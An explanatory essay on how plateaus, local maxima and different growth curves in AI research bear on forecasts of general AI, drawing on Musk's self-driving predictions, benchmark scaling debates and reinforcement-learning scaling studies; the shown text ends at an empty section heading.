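# Plateaus and Local Maxima in AI Research, and What They Imply for Forecasts of General AI

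## The idea and the terms it needs

Research on a hard problem in artificial intelligence (AI) often moves in bursts. A system improves quickly for a while, then reaches a plateau, a period in which gains stay small until researchers change something basic about how the system works. Forecasters of general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, disagree about how much weight to give this pattern. Some think that anyone in the middle of a burst will mistake its speed for the normal speed and so expect general AI too early. Others answer that many teams work on AI in different ways, so a plateau in one project need not slow the field.

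Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a short version of the cautious argument while explaining his own mistakes in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. The interview took place on 6 April 2022 at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, according to Tesla North's *Watch Elon Musk’s TED Interview from Giga Texas* (2022). In 2014 Musk had said that Tesla would sell about half a million cars in 2020, and it came very close. In 2017 he had told Anderson that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York within the year with no human intervention, which did not happen. Anderson asked why self-driving in particular had been so hard to predict.

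Musk replied that the field had seen "so many false dawns", as CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022) quotes him. Developers think they have a handle on the problem and then find that they have "hit a ceiling". In the interview transcript, Musk Words' *Elon Musk* (2022), he said that progress looks like "a series of log curves" on a graph. Each curve rises fairly straight, then tails off as the team starts getting diminishing returns. Each time, the team reaches what he called a local maximum without realising "basically how dumb you were". He said the mistakes seem obvious in retrospect, and he expected "a lot of other people" to run into the same problem.

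Anderson asked whether Tesla's current design could avoid tailing off. Musk granted that his answer might turn out to be "infamous last words", but he was confident that Tesla would solve self-driving in 2022, meaning that the car would be less likely to have an accident than the average person. Anderson pointed out that a sceptic would have heard this every year for five years. Musk agreed that the job might still be undone a year later, but repeated that he thought this was the year. Futurism's *Full Self Defeating* traces his forecasts of unsupervised driving back to 2015, and they had still not come true when CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* reviewed them in June 2026.

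Musk described the trap and then, within a minute or two, made another forecast of the kind that had failed before. He based this forecast on Tesla's progress. The company's software had at first tried to recognise objects in individual images, but a single frame of a street is often ambiguous without a few seconds of video around it. Tesla therefore synchronised the car's eight cameras so that one person could label all the views of a moment together, and then extended the labelling to video from all around the car. Labelling a ten-second clip took several hours at first. Tesla wrote software to do most of the labelling, people corrected the results, and the company fed the corrections back into the software. Musk said that Tesla was close to having one consistent model of everything around the car, and that his own car already drove him around Austin most of the time with no interventions.

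All of that may well have been true, but a team that has just changed its methods will see fast improvement whether or not another plateau lies ahead. The progress Musk saw behind the scenes fitted the last curve in the series and the one before it equally well.

### Three claims in one answer

Musk's answer runs together three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Progress within one approach flattens.
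- A team on the rising part of the curve cannot see where it will bend.
- Forecasts drawn from recent progress therefore come out too early.

A few terms help to keep them apart, and the example of someone who types with two fingers can illustrate nearly all of those terms. Suppose she starts at 10 words a minute, looking at the keys, and reaches 25 after a month. She practises every day and tests herself every week. She sometimes tries a small change, such as moving the keyboard closer or hitting the space bar with her thumb, and keeps it only if her speed goes up. A year later, she has been typing 35 words a minute for months. Her neighbour, who uses all ten fingers and never looks down, types 70.

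An *approach* is a family of designs that share basic choices. Two-finger typing and ten-finger typing are different approaches because they differ in which fingers type and where the typist looks. For a self-driving car, one approach is to write driving rules by hand, and another is to train a single neural network (a program that learns from examples) to turn camera images into steering and braking. It is not always clear whether something is a new approach or a large change within an old one. Tesla's move from single images to video changed the basic choice of input for its software, so it is reasonable to count it as a new approach, though Musk did not say which of his curves belonged to which version of the software.

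*Effort* is whatever someone puts into making progress, such as the typist's hours of practice or an AI team's researcher time, experiments, data, computing power or money. The typist practices by *hill climbing*, which means trying small changes and keeping only the ones that raise the score. The name comes from the image of a walker who takes a step only if it leads upward.

Such a walker stops at the top of whatever hill she happens to be on, even when there is a much higher one across the valley. That is a *local maximum*: a design that no small change improves, although a very different design would be better. The typist has reached one. If she brings in a third finger she gets slower that week, so by her own rule she gives it up. Learning to type with ten fingers would be worse still at first, perhaps 12 words a minute for several weeks, and someone who keeps only what raises the score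 will never get through those weeks. (Engineers have a more exact account of local maxima, but the valley is the main thing.)

A *plateau* is a stretch in which measured performance hardly rises despite continued effort, as on her chart. The effort must continue because a line that goes flat after she has stopped practising shows nothing about two-finger typing. The plateau alone doesn't show what caused it. She may be at a local maximum, she may be tired, or her weekly test may no longer register her progress.

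The *ceiling* is the level that an approach cannot exceed, however much effort goes into it. If nobody can ever type faster than 45 words a minute with two fingers, then the typist stuck at 35 is on a plateau below her ceiling. A good teacher might get her improving again by thoroughly changing her two-finger habits, and she needs a new approach only if she wants to pass 45. Musk blurred this distinction in his answer when he spoke of log curves and hitting a ceiling as if they were the same thing. A logarithmic curve keeps rising forever, though ever more slowly. Unlike a team under a ceiling, a team on such a curve can in principle reach any goal, though the effort required may be absurd.

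### Why the forecast comes out early

After her first month the typist had gained 15 words a minute. A straight line through her results would have predicted that she would match her neighbour's speed three months later, but after a year she was typing at half that speed. Even with correct arithmetic, she could not have seen the slowdown in her results, because it had not happened yet.

She could have asked someone, though. Many people have typed with two fingers for decades, and any of them could have told her roughly where the improvement stops. Researchers working on an unsolved problem mostly have no one to ask. If their team is the first to take an approach this far, nobody else has found its ceiling. This is the main reason to take the claim about the hidden bend more seriously in research than in typing.

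Even so, a hidden bend does not always make a forecast too early. If the typist had only wanted to reach 30 words a minute, the flattening would have delayed her by only a few weeks, because her goal was below the level at which she got stuck. A forecaster who cannot see the bend can still allow for one, as a builder adds a month to the schedule without knowing what will go wrong. The next approach might also arrive quickly and improve faster than the old one did, and then a line drawn through the old results would give a date that is too late. Showing that forecasts from recent progress *usually* come out early takes a record of many forecasts.

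Musk's own record is weak support, because he mentioned other things that could have made his dates early. He said that he wants Tesla's internal schedules to be as aggressive as possible, since work expands to fill whatever time he allows. He was talking about internal targets, but the habit may also have affected what he told the public. He had also misjudged how far away the goal was. He said it took him a while to realise that a self-driving car needs "real-world AI", because people built the roads for human eyes and brains, and a computer has to match both. Similarly, if the typist believed that a job required 40 words a minute and then learned that it required 70, her date would slip even if her progress never slowed.

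CleanTechnica's *A Future Worth Getting Excited About* (2022) reads the forecasts more charitably, as honest reports of how things looked to Musk on the day he made each one. This reading has some merit, because the 2014 sales forecast was just as bold and came true, and Musk added that he had expected Tesla's vehicle output to grow by 50% and had seen 80%. If he were simply too optimistic about everything, he should have missed those as well. The difference may be that selling ten times as many cars requires a company to build more of something it already knows how to build, while nobody yet knew which design would work for self-driving. But this compares only two or three forecasts by one person, who picked some of them himself after complaining that the press reports only his misses.

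### General AI and timelines

In discussions of AI, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The best timelines are probability distributions, because they show how uncertain the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster might put 10% on arrival within three years, 50% within ten and 80% within thirty. A forecast such as "This is the year" leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks a later date is.

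The words "a stated level" matter too, as the changing goals for self-driving show. In 2017 the goal was a trip across the United States with no intervention. In 2022 it was fewer accidents than the average person, and Musk accepted Anderson's suggestion that this meant many cities and circumstances but not all of them. A company could reach any one of these goals years before the others. Similarly, doing nearly all human cognitive work is a very demanding standard for general AI. A forecaster with a narrower standard, such as AI that can do a programmer's job, may give a much earlier date without disagreeing with forecasters who use the demanding one.

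The claim that forecasts come out early matters for timelines because forecasters have to rely heavily on recent progress. Nobody has built general AI, so there are no earlier cases to average. Suppose a forecaster extends a line through recent test results and it reaches her chosen level in eight years. If she trusts the line, she will put most of her probability near that date. If she takes the hidden bend seriously, she will leave some probability there in case the present approach is enough, and spread much of the rest over later years in case somebody has to find another. She should also keep a little for earlier years, since a new approach may be faster. She cannot tell from the line how far to move the distribution, because that depends on how many new approaches general AI still requires, which could be zero, and how long each will take to find.

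Musk did not apply the argument to general AI. On a plain reading, the "other people" he expected to be caught were others working on self-driving. Extending his remark to general AI assumes that the two problems are alike in the relevant ways. In both, the goal is something no machine has done before, and no one knows how far the current approach can go. But the problems may differ in how much error they tolerate. A car that fails once in a thousand trips is useless as a driver, while much cognitive work tolerates errors that someone can catch and correct. General AI also has many teams working towards it, and only one of them needs to find the next approach.

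Musk also did not think that the plateaus put self-driving out of reach. He told Anderson that whether a radical technology happens at all matters more than whether it is a few years late. His version of the argument from plateaus is about when a technology will arrive. But a few years can matter a great deal to someone who has to decide how soon a law or a safety method must be ready.

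## Logarithmic, power-law and logistic curves

A team whose gains are shrinking has to decide whether to keep spending, and the right decision depends on which kind of curve it is on. Logarithmic, power-law and logistic curves look alike once they start to flatten. Musk mentioned a ceiling alongside his "log curves", but a logarithmic curve keeps rising without one.

### What more effort buys

On a *logarithmic curve*, the score y depends on effort x like this:

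y = a + b ln x

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is the score after one unit of effort, and b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the score, b ln 2, or about 0.7b. Each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before, but the score keeps rising without limit.

People usually write a *power law* in terms of mistakes:

error = a x^(−α)

Now a is the error after one unit of effort, and α sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of effort multiplies the error by the same fraction, 2^(−α). If α is 0.322, that fraction is 0.8, so every doubling removes a fifth of the remaining errors. The error never reaches zero, but enough effort can bring it as close to zero as a team likes, unless some errors are unavoidable, as when a recording is too noisy for anyone to transcribe. In that case researchers add a constant to the formula, and no amount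 of effort brings the error below that constant.

A *logistic curve*, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, always has a ceiling:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t is time, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve starts to flatten. Long before t₀, the score grows almost exponentially. At t₀, it is half of K. Long after t₀, the score is so close to K that further spending barely raises it, and only a new approach with a higher K would help.

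The table shows three imaginary teams whose results follow the formulas 20 + 14.43 ln x (logarithmic), 50x^(−0.322) (power-law) and 80 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 8))) (logistic), where x is total effort and t is time in months. We assume that the logistic team puts in one unit of effort a month, so t equals x.

| Effort so far | Logarithmic: score | Power law: failures per 100 tries | Logistic: score |
|---|---|---|---|
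| 1 | 20 | 50.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 32.0 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 25.6 | 40.0 |
| 16 | 60 | 20.5 | 78.6 |
| 32 | 70 | 16.4 | 80.0 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 5.4 | 80.0 |

The logistic team gains almost 39 points when it goes from 8 units of effort to 16, the largest gain from any doubling in the table. Its next doubling adds less than two points, and after that more effort makes no noticeable difference. The logarithmic team never gains as much from one doubling, but it can reach any score with enough effort. Going from 120 points to 220 would take it about a million units. The power-law team needs nearly nine times as much effort each time it halves its failures.

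Whether the logarithmic and power-law teams should continue therefore depends on cost. A goal that is too expensive today can become affordable if effort gets cheaper.

### Progress by date and progress by effort

Most charts of AI progress have dates along the bottom, and effort in AI has not stayed constant from one date to the next. Suppose that effort grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = e^(gt). Put this into the logarithmic formula:

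y = a + b ln(e^(gt)) = a + bgt

If the logarithmic team in the table doubles its effort every year, it gains ten points every year, so a chart of its scores over time is a straight line with no sign of diminishing returns. But the first ten points took one unit of effort, and the most recent ten took 512.

The line bends only when effort stops growing exponentially, and how sharply it bends depends on what x counts. If x is the computing power used to train one system, the score stays the same when next year's system gets the same amount. If x counts all the work the team has ever done, a level budget still adds to the total. The imaginary team has put in 1,024 units, about half of them in the past year. Another 512 units each year would add about six points in the first year, four in the second and three in the third.

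Exponential growth has a similar effect on a power law, making the error fall by the same percentage every year. On a logistic curve, it only helps a team reach the ceiling sooner.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop in the near future, because he thought each equal gain in intelligence adds more economic value than the last. If both claims are right, progress should be steady despite steeply diminishing returns, for as long as investment keeps growing exponentially.

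Money is only part of x, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. These savings work like extra effort, so if a company also trains with four times as much computing power each year, its effective effort grows 24-fold. If its computing power then stopped growing while the savings continued, its score would keep rising at 56% of the old speed, because ln 6 is 56% of ln 24. But counting on the savings alone is risky. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed more of the past improvement to growing computing power than to better algorithms.

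Part of the effort can also grow faster than the whole for a while. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. A company can increase this training tenfold without increasing its total computing power much when the training uses a tiny share of that total, but not once the share is large. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the fast progress of recent models would slow in 2026 or 2027.

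A chart that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how much the choice of horizontal axis can matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported the log-perplexity of the company's models after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over a long text.

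In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that OpenAI's pretraining loss figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka took the chart of loss over time as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which seems right. He also asked for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show whether a unit of computation now achieves more. It would if OpenAI has found better ways to train, but not if OpenAI has only started to increase its computing power much faster. The dates alone do not show which happened.

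### Scores that run out at 100%

The vertical axis can mislead too. Nobody can score above 100% on a test, so a system's score will flatten near that limit even if the system keeps improving. Ho and colleagues point out that scores also flatten at the bottom, where a bad system and a much worse one both score zero.

One remedy is to convert scores to *log-odds*. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% correspond to log-odds of about 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A system starting at 50% and gaining one unit of log-odds a year would therefore gain 23 percentage points in the first year, then 15, then 7, then 3. Its progress would seem to be approaching a plateau on a chart of percentages, but would be a straight line on a chart of log-odds.

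When errors are rare, the log-odds of success nearly equal minus the logarithm of the error rate. So if the power-law team doubles its effort every year, and each doubling cuts its failures by a fifth, its log-odds will eventually rise by nearly the same amount each year.

Log-odds do not remove every false plateau. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will plateau at 95% on either scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) handles this problem on one test by measuring how far a model has progressed from random guessing to the best attainable score. With four options per question and 5% bad answers, a raw score of 60% would count as 50%, since it is halfway between 25% and 95%. A score of 100% also has infinite log-odds, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats anything above 99.5% as 99.5%.

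Nobody has shown that log-odds are the right scale. By definition, they treat a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but the two may not require the same increase in mathematical ability, and it isn't obvious how to test whether they do.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

A sceptical argument from August 2026 applies this doubt to every measure of AI capability. Describing progress as exponential or slowing requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of "better", just as each centimetre is the same amount of "taller". According to the argument, no such scale exists for AI.

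The argument compares two popular charts. One shows the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen roughly linearly, although Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that they rose 90% faster after April 2024. The other shows *time horizons* on software tasks, measured by the research non-profit METR, which have grown exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Someone might expect steady improvement after seeing only the first chart, but explosive growth after seeing only the second.

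But the two charts show almost the same thing on different vertical scales. To build the index, Ho and colleagues stitched together the results of about 200 models on about 40 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, and chose the numbers that best fit this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is also a logistic curve, but with capability on the horizontal axis instead of time. If s is 1, a model one unit above a test's difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The units of the index are therefore effectively log-odds.

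Time horizons come from a similar formula. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses a baseline version in which the log-odds that a model completes a task are A − β log₂ t, where A is the model's ability, t is the time in minutes a skilled person needs and β is the same for all models. The time horizon is the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success. The log-odds are then zero, so log₂ t = A/β and the time horizon is 2^(A/β). If A/β is 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, the time horizon is 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes. The time horizon grows exponentially while ability rises linearly, because ability is in the exponent.

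Nguyen and Fithian tested the connection on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They estimated each system's ability with a more flexible statistical model, applied a simple rescaling, used the results as exponents, and got almost exactly METR's time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) similarly shows that the overall percentage of tasks solved and the mix of task lengths are enough to recover the exponential trend, without knowing *which* tasks a system solved.

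The sceptical argument suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for that person, so the exponential mostly reflects how long people take over hard tasks. Someone fluent in Russian might read a page of a Russian newspaper in five minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary and a grammar book might need eight hours. The beginner takes about a hundred times as long, but few people would call the fluent reader a hundred times better at languages.

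Time horizon also gives odd results as a direct measure of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If time horizon measured capability directly, this upgrade would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

This does not make the exponential trend an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation does not use release dates, so abilities could have risen along any path. They do not dispute the growth, but they find that the scale is uneven even after taking logarithms, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

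### What a ranking can show

If the sceptics are right that a test can show only which of two systems is better, then any vertical axis that keeps the systems in the same order is equally valid, and changing the axis can turn any rising curve into any other. Words such as "exponential", "slowing" and "inflection point" then wouldn't describe AI itself, because they could be true on one axis and false on another. Lizka Vaintrob reaches much the same conclusion in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. She thinks most test scores can rank models loosely and show when a model passes a milestone, but can't show that progress is slowing or that a model is halfway to some goal.

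If new systems fail to beat old ones at all, that is a plateau on every scale, because stretching the scale cannot make a flat line rise. But people usually use the word for a period in which performance *hardly* rises, and judging that requires a unit. A local maximum does not depend on the scale at all, because comparisons are enough to show that every small change makes a design worse and that some distant design is better. A ceiling does not depend on the scale either, if one can name a person or a system that the approach will never beat.

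The date on which a system first beats a given expert doesn't depend on the scale used to plot progress either. In practice, predictions of that date do, because people tend to extend straight lines. Suppose the best time horizon is 1 hour, then 2, then 4 in successive years. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale expects it to keep doubling and reach 32 hours three years later. One who extends the last year's gain of 2 hours in a straight line on a linear scale expects only 10 hours by then, and 32 hours after fourteen years.

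Even the ranking of models can depend on the measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use perplexity as a shared yardstick. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, with a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's own capability index against o3's 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, which would look like a plateau, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's best models gain 13.6 points a year, and at that rate the ten-point rise equals about nine months of progress.

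The explanation, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, the Epoch index still rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as it did for the best open-weight models overall. He was unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a total plateau in pretraining would slow progress on the index by about half.

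### Units that matter in themselves

The best reply to the sceptics is that some units are meaningful without a theory of capability. A car that fails once in two million miles fails half as often as one that fails once in a million, however we define "driving ability", and passengers have good reason to care about the difference. If years of work don't reduce the failure rate, the team is on a plateau that matters, even if some other score is rising. Vaintrob allows for such measures, including time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and studies of how much faster people work with AI's help.

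It is hard to believe that the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more intelligence than all earlier research combined, but easier to believe that a machine that can take on a twelve-hour job saves an employer more than twice as much per job as one that can take on a five-hour job.

This reply holds only to the extent that the measured hours match the hours someone pays for. METR's tasks are software tasks that a program can grade, and the model fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon. An employer who has to check every result saves less than the full twelve hours. The measure may not fit other kinds of work at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried tasks about understanding videos, the time humans took was a poor guide to which tasks the AI could do.

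Log-perplexity is much further from anything people care about in itself. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively. Even a forecaster who knew in 2023 that the probability would reach 47% could not have worked out from it that the model would prove new theorems.

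## Why further gains within one approach cost more

The formulas for these curves describe how progress slows but don't explain why. One reason is that when any team tries out designs and keeps the best, each improvement raises the standard the next design has to beat. Progress therefore slows even if the team keeps working just as hard and always has new things to try.

### Trying designs and keeping the best

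Suppose a team scores each new design, and the scores are random draws from an *exponential distribution* with an average of 1 point. About 37% of designs then score above 1 point, 14% above 2, 5% above 3 and 0.7% above 5. Designs that beat a given score do so by 1 point on average, however high that score is.

The newest of n designs is as likely as any other to be the best, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. When it does, it beats the old record by an average of 1 point. The nth attempt therefore adds 1/n points on average, and the expected score of the best design after n attempts is

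1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This comes to 2.9 points after 10 attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The curve is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 points. To double its score from 7.5 to 15, the team would need about 1.8 million attempts.

The gains stay the same size on average, but the waits between them grow. A team that has made 1,000 attempts has an even chance of making another 1,000 without improvement, whatever the distribution, as long as no two designs tie. This is because the best of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. So a team working at a steady pace can improve its design for three years and then spend the next three on a plateau through bad luck alone.

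The team's overall gain depends on how the scores designs can get are distributed. If all scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, the expected best is 9.1 after 10 attempts, 9.9 after 100 and 9.99 after 1,000, approaching a ceiling of 10. If a few designs are vastly better than the rest, the best score can grow by a fixed percentage with every doubling of attempts. The team can't easily tell from early attempts which case it is in, because the cases differ mostly in rare designs it has not yet seen.

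Researchers first used this kind of search to explain why production gets cheaper. Since a 1936 study of aircraft production, they had often found that the cost of making an item falls as a power law in the number of items made so far. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical case in which the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, proposed that manufacturers search at random through a fixed set of possible techniques and keep the cheapest one they have found.

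If all costs between $0 and $100 are equally likely, the cheapest technique should cost about $10 after 9 attempts, $1 after 99 and 10 cents after 999. Each success halves the lowest cost on average, but halving it doubles the average number of attempts needed for the next success. The lowest cost therefore follows a power law in the number of attempts, although the search is the same as the one that gave a logarithmic curve. If the team divides each cost by $100 and takes minus the natural logarithm as the score, the scores follow exactly the exponential distribution in the first example.

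Muth's theory also fits two facts that a smooth power law does not: factories improve irregularly, and their costs eventually stop falling. In the theory, a factory searches a fixed set of techniques, so its costs stop falling once it finds the cheapest one.

### Parts that depend on one another

So far each attempt has replaced a whole design at once. Engineers usually change one part at a time, and the change often forces them to alter other parts too. McNerney and colleagues built a simple model of this. A design has many parts, each with its own cost, and the team repeats the same steps:

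1. Pick a part at random.
2. Replace it and every part that depends on it with new versions, whose costs are random.
3. Keep the new versions only if together they cost less than the old ones.

Let d be the number of parts that each change affects, including the part the team picked. In the long run, the cost of the whole design falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with the exponent

α = 1 / (γd)

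Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and it equals 1 if all costs in the possible range are equally likely. In that case, to halve the design's cost, the total number of attempts must double if each change affects only one part, grow 8-fold if each change affects three parts, and grow about 1,000-fold if each change affects ten.

This happens because linked parts have to turn out cheap at the same time. Halving the cost of a part that stands alone halves the chance that a random new version will be cheaper still, while halving the costs of three parts that change together cuts that chance to an eighth. The eventual rate of improvement doesn't depend on the total number of parts. If each change affects three parts, a machine with 1,000 parts takes longer to get going than one with ten, but then improves at the same rate.

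With γ = 1 and d = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about a fifth, which matches the typical figure from factories. This match isn't strong evidence for the model, because γ is hard to measure separately and some value of it would fit almost any power law. McNerney and colleagues suggested a better test, comparing engineers' diagrams of how parts interact with the cost histories of the same technologies, but did not carry it out.

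The model behaves differently when some parts have more connections than others. A part can get cheaper when the team picks either that part or another part that affects it, and its speed of improvement depends on the easiest of these ways. If even the easiest way to improve one part is harder than for the others, that part improves most slowly and comes to account for most of the cost. In one simulated design, a single part of this kind held back the other six. The total cost hardly moved for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the team found a better version of that part.

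A chart of those costs shows the same bursts and plateaus that Musk described at Tesla, even though the simulated team never changes its approach. So an outsider who sees fast progress, a plateau and then fast progress again can't conclude that the team needed a new approach, because it may have fixed a bottleneck in the old one.

Real engineers also don't work at random, and McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better than their model. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models leave out science, which can give engineers possibilities outside the original set. McNerney and colleagues' model does suggest that a team could speed up progress by redesigning the product so that its parts depend less on one another. A team that does this is arguably starting a new approach.

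### Ideas that get harder to find

These models describe hypothetical teams, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for evidence in data from real industries, products and firms that further gains take more research. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The paper calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

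Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. From 1971 to 2014, the number of researchers grew by an average of about 7% a year, and each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. These increases were small enough for the industry to sustain for four decades.

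Chipmakers also replaced many of their manufacturing methods over those decades. The new methods kept the doubling going but did not restore the productivity of the 1970s. This matters for forecasts of general AI because a field can keep finding new approaches and still need more effort for each gain.

The main objection to the measure concerns how it counts research. The blog Nintil questions both the researcher numbers and the use of wages to adjust spending. Even if wages rose an extra 1% each year, research productivity in chips still falls by 5.8% a year. It is harder to decide what to count as research on chip density, because some of the spending also made chips cheaper or reduced their power use, and a measure of density alone leaves out those gains.

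The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find also depends on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling as the same amount of progress, although doubling from a billion transistors adds a million times as many as doubling from a thousand. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Percentages are still a sensible choice for economists, who measure growth that way.

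### Computing power and reinforcement learning

AI researchers can measure one kind of effort, computing power, much more exactly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law with the computing power used in training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar power laws for programs that recognise or generate images.

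Those laws describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which comes after it, seems to level off much sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how it does so. (A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training, had the model try each of them 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted this curve to the share of correct answers, R:

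R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of computing power in place of time.

For the recommended recipe, A is 61%, C_mid is about 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 1.92. The model therefore makes half of its total gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours, 79% by 5,000, 93% by 10,000 and 98% by 20,000.

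Some changes to this recipe raised the ceiling, and all of them also moved the halfway point later:

| Version of the recipe | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens, or pieces of text, instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| More answers in each training step (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| A much larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

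A team that compared the versions after a short run could easily reject longer answers or larger steps, because the versions with higher ceilings improve more slowly at first. The larger model is an exception, since it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning.

Other changes mainly affected speed. One ran the chips in a way that left them idle less often, and others changed how the training signal was averaged and rescaled.

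The line between ceiling and speed is less clear than these results suggest. In an early experiment, Khatri and colleagues found that the software that wrote the answers and the software that learned from them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A better formula for learning from the answers also raised it substantially. But when the researchers took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling never moved by more than about 2 points, their margin of error. Removing the precise arithmetic made almost no difference, even though adding it to the same small model had earlier raised the ceiling by nine points.

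*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that numerical precision and the learning formula mostly change speed, while data, model design and the quality of answer-checking can move the ceiling. That fits the finished recipe better than the early experiments. A is best understood as the ceiling of one complete combination of choices. A small repair was enough to get past the 52% limit, which had looked like a property of reinforcement learning on this model.

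Khatri and colleagues also tested whether the start of a run could predict the rest. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the results up to 100,000 hours followed it closely. This test was easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted curve, the model had already made about 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours. The second half could add at most about 3 percentage points.

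The paper's comparison of the logistic curve with a power law is more informative. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, but 74% when the data before 5,000 hours were left out. The logistic curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off at about 65%. The method works only for stable training, though. One popular recipe broke down after about 6,000 hours because too many of its answers exceeded the length limit.

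### What later studies found about the ceiling

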